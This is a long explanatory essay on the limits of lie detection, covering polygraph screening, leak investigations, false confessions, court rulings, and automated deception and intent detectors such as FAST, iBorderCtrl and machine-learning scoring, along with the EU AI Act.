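Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who specialized in Soviet intelligence, volunteered to spy for the KGB in 1985, according to *Ames: Too Many Weaknesses*. His betrayal led to the execution of ten Soviet officials who were working for the CIA. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, according to *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024), by the Washington public broadcaster WETA. By 1989 at least one colleague was suspicious of his sudden wealth, which he attributed to his wife's family. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) records that the FBI arrested him on February 21, 1994.

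Two passes do not show that Ames used countermeasures. Under the lenient cut-off in the earlier example, eight out of ten spies pass without them. If the results were independent, 64% would pass twice, and a quarter would do so even under the middle cut-off. Passing twice should also have done little to reassure the CIA. With the lenient cut-off and one spy per 1,000 employees, two independent passes lower the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,550. If spies have learned to beat the test, two passes lower it even less.

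## Why do institutions keep using it, and what has that done?

Institutions keep using the polygraph mainly because people who take it often admit things they would otherwise hide. An agency can get those admissions, and perhaps frighten some employees out of misconduct, even if the charts don't help detect lies. The National Research Council calls such benefits utility and separates them from validity. It found many anecdotes about confessions but no direct scientific evidence of how useful the test is. Fear of the test can lead people to make false admissions as well as true ones, and an agency that trusts the test too much may become easier to spy on.

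### Confessing to a machine that does nothing

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a way to get franker answers about prejudice and other embarrassing attitudes. They attached volunteers to an impressive machine that measured nothing, and told them it could read their true feelings from tiny muscle movements. To convince them, the researchers secretly copied a questionnaire the volunteers had already filled in, then had the machine "detect" the same opinions. Jones and Sigall called the method the bogus pipeline, because the volunteers thought the machine had a direct line to their minds. In an experiment published the same year, white American students described Black Americans less favourably when attached to such a machine than when they filled in a rating scale without it. Presumably they would rather admit a prejudice than be caught hiding it.

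A polygraph examiner who "detects" a number that the bookkeeper drew from a stacked deck is using the same trick. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. It concluded that any technique is likely to produce confessions if people believe that it will probably catch liars and that failing will have serious consequences. An examiner whose suspects often confess therefore has good reason to think the session works, even though the confessions are little evidence that the sensors contribute.

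Deterrence is harder to study, because nobody can count the leaks that employees decided against. If an agency tests its staff and has few known leaks, the test may have frightened people, or few of them may have wanted to leak. In 2006, a government report on a series of scientific workshops listed deterrence among the polygraph's benefits, although it also found little theory linking human reactions to deception. The Council said only that testing may deter people, and it expected evidence against the test's validity to weaken this effect in the long run. A foreign intelligence service can also tell its agents that the test can be beaten, so the people an agency most wants to deter may be the least afraid of it.

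### The weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy had to decide whether such benefits justified a test that a review it had commissioned found too inaccurate. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* traces the story to 1998, when American intelligence found signs that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. Lee took a polygraph test that year on the department's orders, and the National Research Council notes that people interpreted the results differently. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage but indicted him on 59 counts of other security breaches. He pleaded guilty to one, unlawfully keeping national security information.

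In March 1999 the department began its first polygraph screening programme, testing about 800 people in high-risk posts. It argued that the programme would deter leaks and give early warning of them, speed up interim security clearances, and let employees under suspicion settle the matter quickly. A test can deter people without being accurate, but it should not speed up a clearance or settle a suspicion unless a pass is good evidence of loyalty.

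The planned size of the programme changed repeatedly. In August 1999 the department proposed testing 3,000 people, and that autumn Congress ordered the programme to cover 13,000. In December, after protests at the laboratories, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said testing 800 would be enough, but Congress expanded the programme again the following year. A panel set up by the House intelligence committee found that many laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to the polygraph. The panel thought the results were not definitive but considered the test essential to the department's defences against spying.

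In 2001 Congress told the Department of Energy to design a new programme that took account of the National Research Council's review, which was then under way. The review concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees, but in April 2003 the department proposed to keep its existing rules. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham argued that this was compatible with the review, because the department used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The Council had recommended that limit, but only for agencies that kept screening despite its conclusion.

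Senators from both parties objected. Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman of the Senate energy committee, called the system "too much an affront", and Jeff Bingaman, its senior Democrat, warned that it could create false confidence. In September 2003 the department's deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, proposed cutting the number of people covered from possibly more than 20,000 to about 4,500. He also wanted to add random tests, and quoted the Council's view that they probably deter people better than tests at fixed intervals.

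The final rule, issued in October 2006, went further and ended routine screening without a specific cause. Employees had to take a test if, for example, a security evaluation suggested secret contacts with a foreign power, another agency required one for an assignment, or the department was investigating a specific incident. But random selection also counted as a cause, so the department could still test people it had no reason to suspect. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. Examiners had to record every session on video. The rule was still in effect in February 2009, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it.

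The department read the review's conclusions and at first kept its programme, so the conclusions alone were not enough to change the policy. They probably mattered because Congress had told the department to take them into account and senators kept pressing it to do so. The Defense Department, meanwhile, expanded its testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), it reported 11,566 examinations in 2002 and 24,206 in 2011, not counting those by two of its intelligence agencies. With those agencies included, the 2011 total was 43,434.

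### What the 1988 Act left out

By a common estimate, polygraph examiners gave about two million tests a year in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them for private employers rather than the government. The Senate heard testimony that the tests harmed 400,000 workers a year. Nobody could have counted these workers, because in most cases nobody knew who had told the truth. But if almost all of the two million people tested were honest, a false positive rate of 20% would produce about 400,000 wrongful failures. The figure is therefore plausible, though not every failure would have cost someone a job.

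The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a test, and from punishing workers who refuse one. It allows tests of certain job applicants at security firms and at companies that make or distribute controlled drugs. An employer investigating a theft can also ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects them. The bookkeeper's employer could have requested a test about the missing $800 after setting out its grounds in writing, but it could not have dismissed the bookkeeper solely for failing. It would also have needed supporting evidence, which could be the same evidence that justified the test.

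The Act does not restrict federal, state or local governments when they test their own employees. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act also lets the federal government test many contractors, including those who work for intelligence agencies or have access to top secret information. The government can therefore screen nuclear physicists for espionage, while a supermarket generally cannot screen its cashiers for petty theft, a far more common offence. A missed spy can do much more harm than a dishonest cashier, which may justify accepting more false alarms, but it doesn't make the test any better at finding spies.

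### The leak hunts of 2025 and 2026

The government's exemption also allows it to test employees it suspects of talking to journalists. In March 1983, President Reagan directed agencies to change their rules so they could require employees with access to classified information to take polygraph tests during leak investigations, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The second Trump administration has used the test for this purpose in several departments.

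In February 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ordered that every polygraph test in the department include a question about unauthorised contact with the media or nonprofit organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks* (2025). In April, FBI Director Kash Patel told the bureau to begin using polygraphs to identify leakers (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026) reports that Patel ordered tests for more than two dozen current and former members of his security detail, as well as other employees. Some questions went beyond leaks. In polygraph tests and interviews, the bureau asked agents and senior staff whether they had "cast aspersions" on Patel, according to a New York Times report summarised in AlterNet's *'Alarming quest for fealty'*.

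The Pentagon announced its own inquiry in a March 2025 memo about "recent unauthorized disclosures" (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation that could include polygraphs*, 2025). Over several weeks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team polygraphed members of an advisory group on drug cartels and border security. Lamothe and Nakashima, in *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House*, report that the White House ended the tests after Patrick Weaver, one of Hegseth's own advisers, complained that he might have to take one. One result that became public, that of Colonel Ricky Buria, a military aide, was inconclusive. Hegseth later made him a senior adviser.

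Hegseth also threatened to polygraph Lieutenant General Douglas Sims, the director of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers. He later dropped a plan to promote Sims, though the two may be unrelated. In April, Hegseth had fired three senior appointees and accused them of leaking. They disputed the accusation, and by July his team had presented no evidence against them.

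By October 2025, Pentagon officials had drafted a plan to give random polygraph tests to staff in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which together have more than 5,000 people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025) reports that the plan did not yet have approval. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, thought it was meant to intimidate staff and ensure loyalty rather than to counter foreign spies. A former senior defense official saw "some goodness" in testing people with access to secrets, but also called the measures scare tactics.

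In August 2026, investigators polygraphed about 50 military and civilian members of the Joint Staff. Citing the New York Times, Loving (2026) says in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that the inquiry concerned leaks about the Iran war, especially about a munitions shortage the war had caused. According to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, officials confirmed that some of the highest-ranking people in the American military took the tests.

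A leak inquiry resembles a specific-incident test in some ways, because investigators can ask who supplied a particular story. But the Joint Staff members had to say whether they had given unauthorised information to any journalist, which is closer to a screening question. Suppose one of the 50 was the source, and the test failed 80% of leakers and 16% of everyone else. About eight people who had leaked nothing would fail, and the source would have a one-in-five chance of passing.

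The Justice Department took a different approach in November 2026. McHardy, citing Bloomberg, reports that Jordan Fox, the attorney general's chief of staff, told political appointees at a meeting that one of them was a leaker. Fox gave them 48 hours to confess and warned that they could otherwise face polygraph tests. A department spokesperson defended the warning, saying that leaks about investigations could endanger the public and interfere with prosecutions. Such a threat works like the bogus pipeline, except that officials don't need a machine. It can produce a confession before the deadline whether or not the test is accurate.

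The agencies appear to have published no figures on how many people failed these tests, how many confessed or how many leakers they found. The tests may still have discouraged leaks, but they could also discourage lawful conversations, since an employee who isn't sure which contacts with a journalist or a charity count as "unauthorised" may avoid them all.

### Sex offenders on licence in Britain

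Probation services in England and Wales use the polygraph to supervise people who have been convicted. The Offender Management Act 2007 allowed the government to make testing a condition of release for serious sex offenders, and the government introduced the tests nationally in 2014 after a pilot in the Midlands. An examiner may ask, for instance, whether the offender has had forbidden contact with a child. Probation staff cannot send someone back to prison just for failing a test, but they can if the person admits breaking the conditions of release. Prosecutors cannot use the charts or anything the offender says during the session as evidence against them in a criminal trial.

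Researchers at the University of Kent, led by Theresa Gannon, compared offenders in the pilot with similar offenders under ordinary supervision. About three-quarters of the tested offenders disclosed something relevant to their supervision, treatment or risk, while about half of the others did. In the CREST debate, Don Grubin defends the tests because offenders disclose more when they take them, while Aldert Vrij doubts what the disclosures prove.

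The pilot is better evidence of utility than an agency's count of confessions, because it had a comparison group. But officials did not assign offenders to the two groups at random, and the tested offenders also had extra sessions with a trained questioner. The pilot therefore can't show how many of the extra disclosures came from the polygraph rather than the additional questioning, or whether an inert machine would have worked as well. Some offenders might also admit to something minor, or invent something, to satisfy an examiner who won't accept a denial. To find out whether testing reduces crime as well as increasing disclosures, researchers would have to compare the reoffending rates of tested and untested offenders, which is difficult because many sexual offences never come to light.

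Even so, the polygraph is better suited to supervising offenders than to finding spies. Probation officers deal with people who have already committed serious offences, and can often check what they say. If a man admits that he has been visiting a house where children live, his officer can contact the family and tighten his conditions without knowing whether his polygraph chart was accurate. Passing the test is more dangerous, because the officer may take it as a reason to watch him less closely.

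### Admissions that are false

In January 1990, police in Peekskill, New York, took 16-year-old Jeffrey Deskovic for a polygraph test about the rape and murder of a classmate. According to a 2007 review for the county prosecutor, the session lasted hours and the examiner told him he had failed. He then confessed. DNA tests before his trial showed that the semen came from someone else, but the jury convicted him. He spent about 16 years in prison before a new DNA comparison identified the murderer in 2006.

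Experiments suggest that false evidence makes innocent people more likely to confess. In 1996 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had pressed. Among students who typed slowly, 35% signed a confession when there was no witness, and 89% signed when another person falsely claimed to have seen them press the key. A polygraph examiner who tells an innocent suspect that the machine has detected a lie is also presenting false evidence. But the students had much less to lose than a murder suspect, so these percentages don't apply directly to police interrogations.

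The test's usefulness therefore depends on how many innocent people confess, as well as how many guilty ones. A confession is more useful when it includes a fact that investigators didn't already know and can check, such as where the thief hid the empty cash box. A confession that only repeats what the examiner suggested adds little evidence beyond the failed test.

The test can also harm people who don't confess. According to the Federation of American Scientists, when Defense Department employees react strongly to a question and cannot give a satisfactory explanation, examiners may test them repeatedly until the issue is resolved. Those who already hold a clearance may get only conditional access to secrets. A guilty employee can end the questioning by admitting something minor, but an innocent employee with nothing to admit may have no way to end it. Honest applicants who failed the FBI's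 test were in the same position.

### Courts keep out the charts but admit the confessions

Most American courts had excluded polygraph results under *Frye*, and the Supreme Court allowed a complete ban in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman who had helped Air Force investigators with drug cases, denied using drugs in a polygraph test. The examiner found no sign of deception, but a urine test showed methamphetamine. A military rule of evidence barred him from using the polygraph result at his court-martial, and he argued that the rule violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

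The Court upheld the rule by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was no scientific consensus that polygraph evidence was reliable, and that the government could therefore exclude it altogether. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues agreed with the result but doubted that a complete ban was wise. They also found it inconsistent for the government to call the test inaccurate in court while relying on it for vital security decisions. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens also pointed to the Defense Department's heavy use of the test.

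The government could answer that a criminal trial requires better evidence than a decision about whom to investigate. That would be a fair defence of using a failed test as a lead. The argument is less convincing when an agency uses a pass to clear someone, or when a failed test effectively ends someone's career.

*Scheffer* permits a ban on polygraph evidence but does not require one. Many states exclude polygraph results entirely, others admit them if both sides agreed to this before the test, and New Mexico lets judges admit them without such an agreement. But even where the results are excluded, judges will usually admit a confession that followed a failed test if the suspect made it voluntarily, so police still have much of their reason for using the polygraph.

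### The best case for keeping it

Defenders can point to large numbers of admissions. A Defense Department study, described by the Federation of American Scientists, counted 3,903 admissions of misconduct in 2010–11, ranging from minor security violations and undisclosed foreign contacts to serious crimes. According to the study, in most cases the department would not otherwise have learned of the misconduct. If even a small fraction of these admissions revealed serious threats, the programme may have prevented harm that background checks would not have.

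An agency may value the polygraph as a structured interview in which people feel unusually strong pressure to be frank. On this view, critics ask the wrong question when they calculate how many loyal employees fail for each spy caught. The Congressional Research Service cites the Office of Technology Assessment's finding that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about what people admitted than about the test results. Supporters also argue that the polygraph is the best tool available for detecting deception and that agencies use it alongside other safeguards. The American Polygraph Association sees no reason to expect a large drop in accuracy when examiners move from investigating specific incidents to screening, because the bodily measurements are the same. That argument is weak, because the questions are different and the test depends on how people react to them.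 The CIA says that classified research supports its use of the polygraph, but outsiders cannot assess that research.

The case for admissions is stronger, but the Defense Department's figure has no comparison group. It doesn't show how many of the 3,903 people would have admitted the same things in an equally long interview with no polygraph or an inert one. Research on other ways of questioning people offers little help. In 2007 the Intelligence Science Board, which advised the director of national intelligence, found that no significant research had been done in more than four decades on whether many American interrogation techniques worked. So nobody can say whether the polygraph gets more information than a good interviewer could without it. The study's total also mixes serious felonies with minor infractions.

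An agency could test whether the polygraph itself draws out admissions by randomly assigning employees to a polygraph session, an equally long interview or a session with a machine that records nothing. If the fake machine produced as many serious admissions as the polygraph, the agency would know that the sensors added nothing. It would then have to decide whether to keep deceiving its staff, and estimate how long they would keep believing the deception.

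### When officials believe the machine

The National Research Council worried more about overconfidence among security officials than among the people they test. Overestimating the polygraph may lead employees to confess or decide against stealing secrets, but it may lead officials to relax other precautions, spend money on testing instead of on something more useful, or drive away skilled people who fail the test or don't want to take it.

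The Department of Energy planned to use polygraphs to speed up interim clearances, so a spy who passed would have had access to secrets sooner than if the department had not used them.

An agency that values the test mainly for deterring wrongdoing and drawing out admissions has a reason to fail few people, since this avoids unnecessary investigations and keeps up morale. Under such a lenient policy, a pass is almost no evidence of loyalty, and officials would have to remember this even as thousands of employees passed every year.

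They would also have to keep this secret, because the test deters people only if they believe it can catch them. The Council pointed out that security officials are potential examinees too. If an agency convinces its employees that the polygraph works, it will probably also convince the officials who decide how much to trust the results.

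## Can cameras, voice analysis and remote sensors detect bad intentions?

Nobody has shown that cameras, voice analysis or remote sensors can detect bad intentions. A polygraph session takes an hour or more and needs a cooperative examinee, so an airport could never give one to every passenger. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, American and European agencies have tried to pick out dangerous people from a distance by their faces, voices, heartbeats or body heat. The sensors are new, and some of the systems use machine learning, but they still infer a state of mind from reactions that innocent people can have too. An intention is also harder to check than a lie about the past.

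### Why an intention is harder to verify

It is harder to check the accuracy of a test for intentions than of a test about past acts. When an examiner asks whether a bookkeeper took $800, the true answer was fixed before the session began. But if the examiner asks whether the bookkeeper plans to take money next Friday, the bookkeeper may be tempted but undecided, or may decide to do it today and change their mind on Thursday. If the test flags the bookkeeper and Friday passes without a theft, a researcher can't tell whether the test was wrong, the bookkeeper changed their mind, or being tested deterred them. Similarly, if guards stop a suspect at a checkpoint, nobody learns what the suspect would have done.

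Researchers usually get round this by assigning intentions. They tell some volunteers to smuggle an object past a guard and count them as the people who mean harm. But these volunteers intend only to follow instructions. Weinberger's *Airport security* reports that Paul Ekman, a psychologist who says he has taught about 1,000 American airport screeners to read faces, calls such tests "totally bogus" because the actors don't face a terrorist's stakes. His objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to any favourable results from role-play, and researchers can't recruit real attackers instead.

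In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reviewed the field for the Defense Department. According to Weinberger, it concluded that claims to detect people's intentions or predict their actions had no scientific support. It also found that reported successes often involved drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants, whose motives and emotions may be quite unlike a suicide bomber's.

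### Sensors in a trailer

In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security began its most ambitious attempt to detect bad intentions, Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST). The program's manager, Robert Burns, says in Drogin's *'Mal-intent' may be the future of security* (2010), "We're trying to detect a crime before it has occurred."

FAST relied on a theory by two psychologists, Daniel and Jennifer Martin, that people reveal an intent to cause harm, which the Martins called "malintent", through a combination of cues, including changes in heart rate, breathing, skin temperature and movement. Software would combine these cues into a single judgment. The theory had little evidence behind it. In 2010 Daniel Martin and his colleagues published what they described as the first peer-reviewed study of the link between bodily measures and intent. Among 40 Arabic-speaking men, they found a connection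 between the intent to deceive and respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the way the heart speeds up and slows down with each breath. The National Research Council had already pointed out that various social and psychological factors influence this measure.

The main sensors in the first version were a thermal camera, which recorded heat from the face, and a laser device called BioLIDAR, which detected the tiny skin movements that pulse and breathing cause in the face and neck. The team also planned to measure blinking, pupil size, body odour and fleeting facial expressions, and experimented with recording fidgeting on a video-game balance board.

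A test of thermal cameras had already shown how easily a small trial can mislead. In 2002 researchers reported in *Nature* that facial heat alone had correctly classified 11 of 12 truthful people and six of eight liars in a mock crime. The National Research Council noted that the experiment had produced usable results from 25 people, and that the researchers had not explained in the paper how they chose these 20. In a separate analysis, the Defense Department's polygraph institute gave the camera an accuracy index of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the polygraph.

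The department demonstrated FAST in September 2008 at an equestrian centre in Maryland. Calvin Biesecker reported in the trade publication *Defense Daily* that 140 volunteers went one at a time through a mobile laboratory, where guards questioned them while the sensors recorded their reactions. According to Solomon's *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'*, the organisers had assigned each volunteer to one of three groups: no malintent, malintent without a device, or malintent with a "disruptive device" to smuggle through.

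Techdirt (2008) quotes the researchers as claiming "about 78% accuracy on mal-intent detection, and 80% on deception." Those figures mean little without the size of each group and the false positive rate. If the three groups were equal in size, a machine that flagged everyone would have been 67% accurate on malintent. The Economist's *If looks could kill* (2008) instead describes the 80% as the share of deceptive volunteers the system detected, and says it also flagged some innocent ones. The organisers would not give details and soon played down the statistics.

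Tuning may also partly explain the 78%. Biesecker reports that the team was still developing its algorithms and was using the volunteers' data to set baselines for them. Burns expected extra sensors to improve accuracy, but in 2010 he claimed a rate in the mid-70s. *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.*, by Weinberger, reports that by 2011 the department was claiming around 70% in the laboratory. The department had just finished a first round of field tests at an undisclosed venue and was still analysing the results.

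In a later phase, the designers wanted to drop the guard's questions and provoke reactions with sounds or pictures, perhaps of a known terrorist. That would speed up the queue but remove the polygraph's main protection for innocent people, the comparison between two kinds of question. Travellers have many reasons to be tense. The psychologist Tom Ormerod told Weinberger that even an iris scan or fingerprint check at immigration raises most legitimate travellers' heart rates.

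### Watching passengers at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, used human observers instead of devices. It began testing its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques programme in 2003. By 2012 it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, watching for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers sent passengers who showed enough of these signs for extra screening. They called the police if they then saw more signs or found, for example, a suspicious document.

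The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Aviation Security* (2013) that screening airport passengers by their behaviour had cost about $900 million since 2007. The GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better. Of the 25 officers it interviewed, 21 said that some of the behavioural signs they looked for were subjective. The rate at which officers referred passengers for further screening also varied widely between airports.

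The TSA cited arrests as evidence of the programme's success. Between January 2006 and November 2009, its officers referred more than 232,000 people for extra screening, and police arrested 1,710 of them, or 0.7%. The arrests were overwhelmingly for matters unrelated to terrorism, such as outstanding warrants. Officials did not know whether the programme had ever caught a terrorist.

In 2011 a study for Homeland Security found that officers using the behavioural signs identified more "high-risk" passengers, such as those with fraudulent documents, than officers who picked people at random. This was the right kind of comparison, but the officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less thoroughly. GAO also criticised the uneven way airports had joined the study. Even a sound result would have shown only that officers could find people with something to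 hide, and most people with false papers don't plan to attack an aircraft.

Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency submitted its evidence. The agency cut its list from 94 signs to 36, which included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. It sent the auditors 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support. Together they covered eight signs, leaving the other 28 without valid evidence.

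The auditors showed only that the agency had no good reason to think those 28 signs worked, not that the signs are useless. The TSA ended the stand-alone programme in the 2017 fiscal year and moved its officers into the ordinary screening workforce. Even a more accurate method would have flagged many innocent people. About 1.3 billion people passed through the programme's checkpoints in two years, so a system that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have stopped 6.5 million innocent people a year.

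### Voices and pupils

Voice stress analysers are supposed to detect tiny tremors in the muscles that produce speech. The National Research Council found "little or no scientific basis" for using them as an alternative to the polygraph. In one experiment, a widely used analyser's scores did not even track stress as measured by more traditional methods.

A later study in an Oklahoma jail had unusually good ground truth, because researchers asked people who had just been arrested about recent drug use and checked their answers with urine tests. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reports that voice analysis caught only 15% of the liars, and calls this worse than chance. That comparison also depends on how many truthful people failed, which was about 8.5%, so the analysers did slightly better than guessing but still missed most of the lies. Arrestees also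 lied much less often than people in an earlier survey at the same jail without the machines, which may have been another bogus pipeline effect. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent three years and £2.4 million trying a voice analysis product before deciding that it was not useful.

EyeDetect, the best-known commercial eye test, uses a camera as the Krakow experiment did, but it is meant to detect lies and not just recognition. People read statements on a screen and answer true or false while the camera records their pupils and eye movements. The theory is that lying takes mental effort, which widens the pupils and changes how people read. Converus, the Utah company that sells the test, has advertised accuracy of about 86%. Much of the published evidence comes from the University of Utah psychologists who invented the test. One of them, John Kircher, became the company's chief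 scientist, and Converus has also supported studies itself. The results may still be right, but a buyer should want confirmation from researchers with no stake in the product.

Biesecker reports that Homeland Security gave a small contract to another company, Veridical Research and Design, to study pupils and deception. The company was trying to tell whether a person's pupils widen because they are thinking hard or because they are nervous. Even if it succeeded, an honest traveller's pupils might widen for either reason.

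### A lie detector for Europe's borders

The European Union gave €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project that began in 2016 and planned pilots at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would register before their journey and answer questions on camera. A program would look for what the developers called "biomarkers of deceit", and a border guard would question anyone the program flagged as likely to be lying.

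The program used 38 measurements, including blinks, head movements, reddening of the face and the traveller's gender. The developers wanted to capture micro-expressions, which last between a 25th and a fifth of a second. Researchers typically film these at 200 frames per second, but iBorderCtrl's camera recorded only 30, so the briefest would appear in one or two frames.

To train the program, the developers asked 32 people to play truthful or deceptive travellers. The deceptive ones received false identities and packed a forbidden item, such as a bag of soap powder that stood in for drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions, including "What is in your case?" The recordings produced 86,586 training examples, but these were short clips of the same 32 people, so they contained far less variety than clips of 86,586 different people would.

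The developers then trained the program on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this with nine different pairs. Average accuracy was 76% for the truthful participants and 74% for the deceptive ones, but accuracy for individual deceptive participants ranged from 10% to 100%. With so much variation among nine people, the true average for liars could plausibly be as low as about 47%, so the program may have been no better than chance at detecting them.

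Accuracy rose from 75% to 95% when the same people appeared in both the training and test data, which suggests how much a careless test can inflate the result. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik regard this second test as unjustifiable. A program that has already seen someone playing a liar may recognise that person's face and habits without having learned anything about lying.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also worked out what would happen if the first figures held at a real border. If 50 of every 1,000 travellers lied, the program would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag 232 honest people, so only about one in seven of those flagged would be lying.

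### What does machine learning add?

A learning program receives recordings labelled, for example, "liar" or "truthful", and adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. It can find patterns too complicated for a human scorer, and it will always give the same chart the same score. That consistency would be an improvement on human interpreters, who can disagree widely about the threshold for calling someone deceptive. But a large neural network can also memorise its training data, even when the labels are random, so the only accuracy that matters is its accuracy on people who were not in that data.

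Heo and Hwang (2025), in *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, applied the method to polygraph charts in South Korea. Volunteers went into an office to clean a desk, and some of them stole a ring from a drawer. All then took a comparison question test and denied the theft. After discarding 13 recordings because of strong movement, the researchers had 78 tests, 42 from thieves and 36 from innocent people. The label for each test came from the role the volunteer had played. The researchers compared their network with two established scoring programs:

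| Program | Thieves correctly classed (of 42) | Innocent people correctly classed (of 36) | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyScore | 17 | 15 | 11 | 35 |
| OSS-3 | 24 | 28 | 25 | 1 |
| New network | 41 | 36 | 0 | 1 |

The comparison probably heavily favours the new network, whose result looks nearly perfect. The researchers divided the 702 pairs of questions, nine from each test, into ten parts, and repeatedly trained the network on nine parts and tested it on the tenth. They don't describe keeping each person's pairs together. If they split them at random, the network had usually trained on other reactions from the same person, with the same label, before being tested on a new one. Unlike the older programs, it could then do well by recognising someone's pulse or breathing, much as iBorderCtrl's program could have recognised faces.

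The network's performance on single pairs of questions supports this suspicion. It correctly identified about 97% of the pairs from thieves, while human scorers using a whole examination are typically right 80% to 90% of the time. Heo and Hwang also compared five network designs and reported final results for the best one. They could check whether the network had learned about deception by testing it only on people whose recordings were not used to train it.

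Even a properly tested network would inherit the weaknesses of its training data. If it were trained on mock crimes, the data would include no innocent people whose jobs or freedom depended on the result, so the network could not learn to tell their fear from a guilty person's. Real cases would include such people, but the labels would usually be examiners' verdicts or the confessions that followed them, so the network would learn the examiners' mistakes too. More data of the same kind would only make it reproduce those mistakes more accurately.

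### What people do with the machine's answer

The designers of both FAST and iBorderCtrl said that a human would make the final decision. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested how people respond to a lie-detection algorithm that judges text instead of bodily signals. They asked 986 people to describe something they planned to do the following weekend, then to write a convincing false plan. The statements were about intentions, but the researchers relied on the writers to say which plans were real.

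Researchers trained a language model on the 1,536 statements that passed a quality check. It classified 67% correctly, compared with 46% for people without its help. The model caught 81% of the false statements but also flagged 47% of the true ones as false.

Another 2,040 people, split into four equal groups, then each judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were false and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. People who had no access to the model accused the writer only 19% of the time. In a second group, where everyone saw the model's verdict, the rate was 30%.

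A third group could buy the verdict for five pence, and 31% did. These buyers accused the writer 58% of the time, and 85% of the time when the model classified the statement as false. They seem to have made more accusations mainly because they saw the verdict, not because they were more suspicious people. In a fourth group, 32% asked to buy the verdict, but the researchers withheld it and refunded their money. Those people made accusations only 28% of the time.

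More accusations were not necessarily a mistake here, since half the statements were false and people without the model accused too few writers. Following the model would do much more harm where lies are less common. If one statement in 20 were false and the model's error rates stayed the same, only about one in 12 of the statements it flagged would be a lie. A border guard who asked for a machine's prediction and then followed it 85% of the time would correct few of the machine's mistakes.

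### What European law allows

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU agency that managed iBorderCtrl's grant after it refused to release many of the project's documents. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. It said the agency could not withhold general assessments of the ethics and legality of such technology, but could withhold information about iBorderCtrl itself to protect the developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice rejected his appeal for wider access in September 2023. Neither court decided whether the lie detector worked or whether a border force could lawfully use it.

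The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban emotion recognition systems at borders, but it classes AI polygraphs and "similar tools" as high-risk when the authorities use them for policing, migration, asylum or border control. Whether the authorities may use them at all depends on other laws. As under the American law of 1988, private employers face tighter limits than the government.

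Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The people using the system must also avoid relying on it too readily, which the accusation experiment suggests will be difficult. The Act requires developers to state how accurate their system is, but sets no minimum accuracy for lie detectors. A developer could meet this requirement with results from volunteers carrying soap powder, if a regulator accepted them as a fair test of real travellers.

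## Does measuring the brain directly solve the problem?

Measuring the brain does not solve the problem, because researchers have found no pattern of brain activity that occurs only when people lie. Brain-scan lie detectors have done well in laboratories, but in one experiment volunteers defeated the scanner by moving a finger or toe. American judges have refused to admit brain-scan results as evidence. Newer systems can turn some brain activity into words, but only if the person cooperates, and knowing what someone is thinking is different from knowing whether they are telling the truth.

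### What a scanner and electrodes measure

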